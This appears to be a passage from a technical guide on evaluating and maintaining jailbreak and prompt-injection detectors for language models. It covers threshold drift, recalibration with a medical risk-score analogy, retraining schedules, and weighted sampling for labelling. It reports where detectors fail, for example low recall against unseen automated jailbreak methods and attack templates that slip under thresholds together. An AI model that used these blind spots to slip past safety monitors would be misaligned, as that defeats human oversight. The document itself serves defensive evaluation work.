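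Attacks built from one template tend to get nearly identical scores, so they fall above or below the threshold together. On Llama-2, recall for one family of these attacks rose from 11% to 100% as the false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. The operator should therefore measure recall separately for each kind of attack.

### When the false-positive rate moves

The worked example assumes that the threshold still flags 1% of harmless messages. Tehabsim and colleagues checked this kind of assumption by setting thresholds to flag 5% of prompts from a curated collection of instructions. On prompts from real users, MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model. This was partly because some of MTK's reference prompts came from the same curated collection, which lowered that collection's scores. But other detectors had the same problem, and 19 of the 20 combinations of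 detector and model flagged more than 5% of a second set of real users' prompts. Thresholds set on one collection of real users' prompts held up better on the other.

Suppose the guard's false-positive rate triples, to 3%. The effect on recall depends on which scores have moved.

| Change | AUROC | False alarms | Caught with the old threshold | Caught after resetting to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
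| None | 0.91 | 100,000 | 334 | 334 |
| All scores rise equally | 0.91 | 300,000 | 506 | 334 |
| Only harmless scores rise | 0.85 | 300,000 | 334 | 191 |

If all scores rise, resetting the threshold restores the original performance. If only harmless scores rise, the guard has become worse at separating the classes, and resetting the threshold removes the extra false alarms but causes more misses. The detectors tested by Tehabsim and colleagues usually caught fewer attacks after the reset. A linear probe on the model Vicuna caught an average of 77% of attacks with a threshold set on curated data and 40% with one set on real users' prompts.

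An operator can watch for this drift without labels by tracking the share of all traffic that the guard flags. When only 1 message in 10,000 is harmful, that share differs from the guard's false-positive rate by at most 0.01 percentage points. A flag rate of 3% where the operator expected 1% almost always means more false alarms. A large wave of attacks could also raise the flag rate, so someone should read a few dozen flagged messages before changing the threshold.

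### Drift and recalibration in EuroSCORE

EuroSCORE, a risk score for heart surgery, shows the simpler kind of drift over a decade. Van Calster and colleagues describe its performance on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland.

| | 2001 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who died | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Average predicted risk | 5.6% | 7.6% |
| Deaths observed for each one predicted | 0.73 | 0.37 |

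The score's AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline, so it still ranked patients about as well as before. But its predicted risks of death became far too high. Patients became older and more of them had recently had a heart attack, so the formula predicted more deaths. Meanwhile, surgery and anaesthetic care improved, and fewer patients died.

Recalibration corrects the percentages and keeps the ranking:

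new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

Changing only a, the intercept, moves every prediction in the same direction. For the 2011 figures, a would be about −1.05, which would lower a predicted risk of 20% to about 8%. Changing b, the slope, makes predictions more or less extreme. To improve the AUROC, the developer must re-estimate the weights of individual predictors (revision) or add new predictors (extension). Binuya and colleagues found wide agreement that recalibration is often enough when the new data differ little from the old, and that revision needs a larger sample because it estimates more numbers.

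An updated model can still be wrong in a new place. EuroSCORE II was built on data from 22,381 patients in 43 countries, according to *Risk Stratification for Postoperative Mortality in Cardiac Surgery*. At a heart-surgery centre in Latin America, 2,600 metres above sea level, it predicted that 3.1% of 1,486 patients would die between 2019 and early 2026, but 7.9% did. *External validation of EuroSCORE II, additive EuroSCORE, and the STS predicted risk* found that the model predicted too few deaths in every full year, with no significant trend. The older additive EuroSCORE came closer, with 1.5 deaths for each one predicted, compared with 2.5 for EuroSCORE II. This steady gap suggests a difference between places, which one local recalibration might largely correct. Repeated recalibration is needed when the gap grows, as it did in Britain.

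For a guard, resetting the threshold corresponds to changing *a*, and retraining corresponds to revision. Retraining can also make a guard worse at detecting attacks it already caught. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's reference prompts with examples shaped like the attacks it was missing. On Llama-3, recall for those attacks rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average recall for the other eleven families fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, average recall for the other families fell from 47% to 10%, and the targeted attacks also became harder to detect. The operator should therefore remeasure recall on the old attacks after every update.

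### Jailbreak detectors over successive months

Attackers cause a kind of drift that didn't affect EuroSCORE. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones, dated from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month of data and left it unchanged. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

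Weekly retraining prevented most of this loss. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the fixed detector caught 95.8% of jailbreaks over the whole period, while the retrained detector caught 99.7%, whether people or the detector itself supplied the labels. Self-labelling worked because the attacks changed slowly, so the detector still recognised most of each week's new versions.

Self-labelling did not work in every setup. When Piet and colleagues trained only a small classifier on top of a frozen language model, which is close to an activation probe, self-labelling lowered recall at a 1% false-positive rate from 96.4% to 95.6%, while human labels raised it to 99.9%. With one week of initial labels instead of a month, self-labelling also did slightly worse than no retraining at that false-positive rate.

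The self-trained detector caught only 10% and 14% of successful attacks from two automated methods that were absent from its data. A slower check caught 51% and 79% of them. It removes the harmful request from a suspicious prompt, inserts ten other harmful requests in its place, one at a time, and counts how many kinds of harmful answer a model gives.

The rate of decline is a weak guide to current attacks. Most of the jailbreaks came from 76 templates on one website, and Piet and colleagues used the site's votes to simulate how often people used each one. They also excluded multi-turn conversations and attackers who study the detector. For planning, a loss of about five points in nine months is therefore better treated as a low estimate than as a typical one.

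Later work supports a faster schedule. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that the security company Sangfor updates in production. The system measures how far each conversation lies from its nearest training examples, groups the most distant ones, and sends any group of at least 30 to human reviewers. Staff also collect new jailbreak techniques from customers, internal tests and forums. Once they confirm a threat, the system generates training data and retrains the guard in 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. In two months it dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without further help. Sangfor employees co-wrote the paper, and the team chose its own standard for success. Still, 15 new threats in two months suggests that an estimate for such a product could be out of date within weeks.

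*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) describes another approach, which monitors incoming prompts for a source of attacks unlike the known ones. An alarm is a good reason to measure recall again, although it does not establish that any one prompt is a successful jailbreak.

### How many messages to label

For validation studies in medicine, Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, recommend at least 100 patients with the outcome, and ideally 200 or more. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, call such rules of thumb a starting point, because precision also depends on the model and the setting. According to *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, 79% of published validations of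 covid-19 models had fewer than 100 patients with the outcome.

At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a random sample of live traffic must contain about a million messages to include 100 harmful ones. At 30 seconds per message, labelling them would take about 8,300 hours, or four years of one person's work. The estimate would still be rough, because with 100 harmful messages and a recall of 33%, the 95% interval extends 9 percentage points either way.

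Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, show why the cost is so high. For a recall R, a base rate π and a standard error of e, the number of random labels needed is

N = R(1 − R) / (e² × π)

If harmful messages are ten times rarer, the study needs ten times as many labels. Estimating a recall of 33% with a standard error of 5 percentage points takes about 890,000 labels.

### Weighted sampling

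The cheaper method is to label suspicious messages more often, then correct for this by weighting each labelled message by one divided by its chance of selection. A message with a 1 in 5 chance of selection counts as five messages.

Suppose the operator runs a second, slower classifier over the 10 million messages. Reviewers label 20,000 of the 100,000 messages it ranks most suspicious and 40,000 of the other 9.9 million, so each labeled message represents 5 messages in the first group and 247.5 in the second. The reviewers find 160 harmful messages in the first group, of which the guard had caught 60, and one in the second, which the guard had missed.

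estimated harmful messages = 160 × 5 + 1 × 247.5 = 1,047.5

estimated recall = 60 × 5 / 1,047.5 = 29%

A random sample of the same size would have contained about six harmful messages. But if the guard had caught that single message in the larger group, the estimate would have been 52%. Messages that look harmless to both classifiers are the main source of uncertainty, but the operator cannot skip them because they include the attacks that evade detection best.

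Using more than two groups reduces this problem. Ideally, each message's chance of selection is proportional to the square root of the probability that it is harmful. Under the normal model, this divides the number of labels by e^(d²/4), provided the second classifier's scores are unrelated to which harmful messages the guard catches. The saving is about 2.5-fold if the second classifier has an AUROC of 0.91 and 15-fold if it has an AUROC of 0.99. A 15-fold saving would reduce 890,000 labels to about 59,000. In practice, both classifiers tend to miss the same messages, so the saving will be smaller. Marchant and Rubinstein label in batches and adjust the chances of selection after each batch, so the operator does not need good probabilities at the start.

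In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) combined weighting with fixed groups and gave each group a share of the labels proportional to its size. They estimated classifiers' overall error rates, which is easier than estimating recall on rare cases. With 100 labels on a set of handwritten digits, where the classifier's error rate was 1%, the method was about nine times as efficient as random sampling. With 500 labels on a credit dataset with a 19% error rate, it was 1.4 times as efficient. On a small cancer dataset, the combined method was 1.65 times as efficient as random sampling, while weighting without groups did no better than random sampling because the scores predicted errors poorly. On another dataset, adding groups gave worse results than weighting alone. An operator should therefore test the design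 on old labelled data before paying for new labels.

### What to report

Collins, Reitsma and colleagues (2015), in *Transparent reporting of a multivariable prediction model for individual prognosis or diagnosis*, set out the TRIPOD guideline, a checklist of 22 items for medical prediction models. Its later extension for clustered data asks researchers to report how results vary between sources. A shorter version for a safety classifier could ask for the following:

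- the target, including its users, unit, period, base rate and attackers
- the exact versions of the tool and the underlying model, with the threshold and the data used to set it
- the source and dates of the test data, the rules for including examples, and the search for duplicates
- the labelling policy, and whether labellers could see the tool's score
- the numbers of harmful and harmless cases from each source, and of distinct attack templates
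- the treatment of outputs that contained no usable verdict
- recall and the false-positive rate for each source, with confidence intervals, and a prediction interval for a new source
- the number of versions compared on the test data, and anything refitted to it
- the known differences between the test data and the target
- each part of the discount, marked as measured, borrowed or guessed
- the date or event after which someone must repeat the estimate, such as a new release of the underlying model

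TRIPOD covers only reporting and warns against its use for grading models. A developer could complete every item for a poor classifier, but readers would then be able to see that it was poor.

### Signs of a bad estimate

An estimate from one external dataset describes one place at one time. Van Calster and colleagues also criticise researchers who call a model validated because its new AUROC exceeds 0.7 or 0.8, or because the new confidence interval contains the old AUROC. Small studies pass the second test more easily, because their confidence intervals are wider and so more likely to contain the old value.

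An estimate without an interval is another warning sign. In the worked example, the estimate is 33% recall, but recall on a new source has a 50% chance of falling outside 19% to 49%.

Some papers refit the threshold on the test data before reporting recall. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, define external validation as applying the model as its developers specified it, without refitting. If all the guard's scores had risen, a refitted threshold would give 33% recall at 1% false positives, but this result would not show that the deployed threshold was producing 200,000 extra false alarms a month.

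The last sign is a single percentage applied to every tool. Fomin's probes lost about twice as much performance on some language models as on others, so no single percentage would have been right for all of them.
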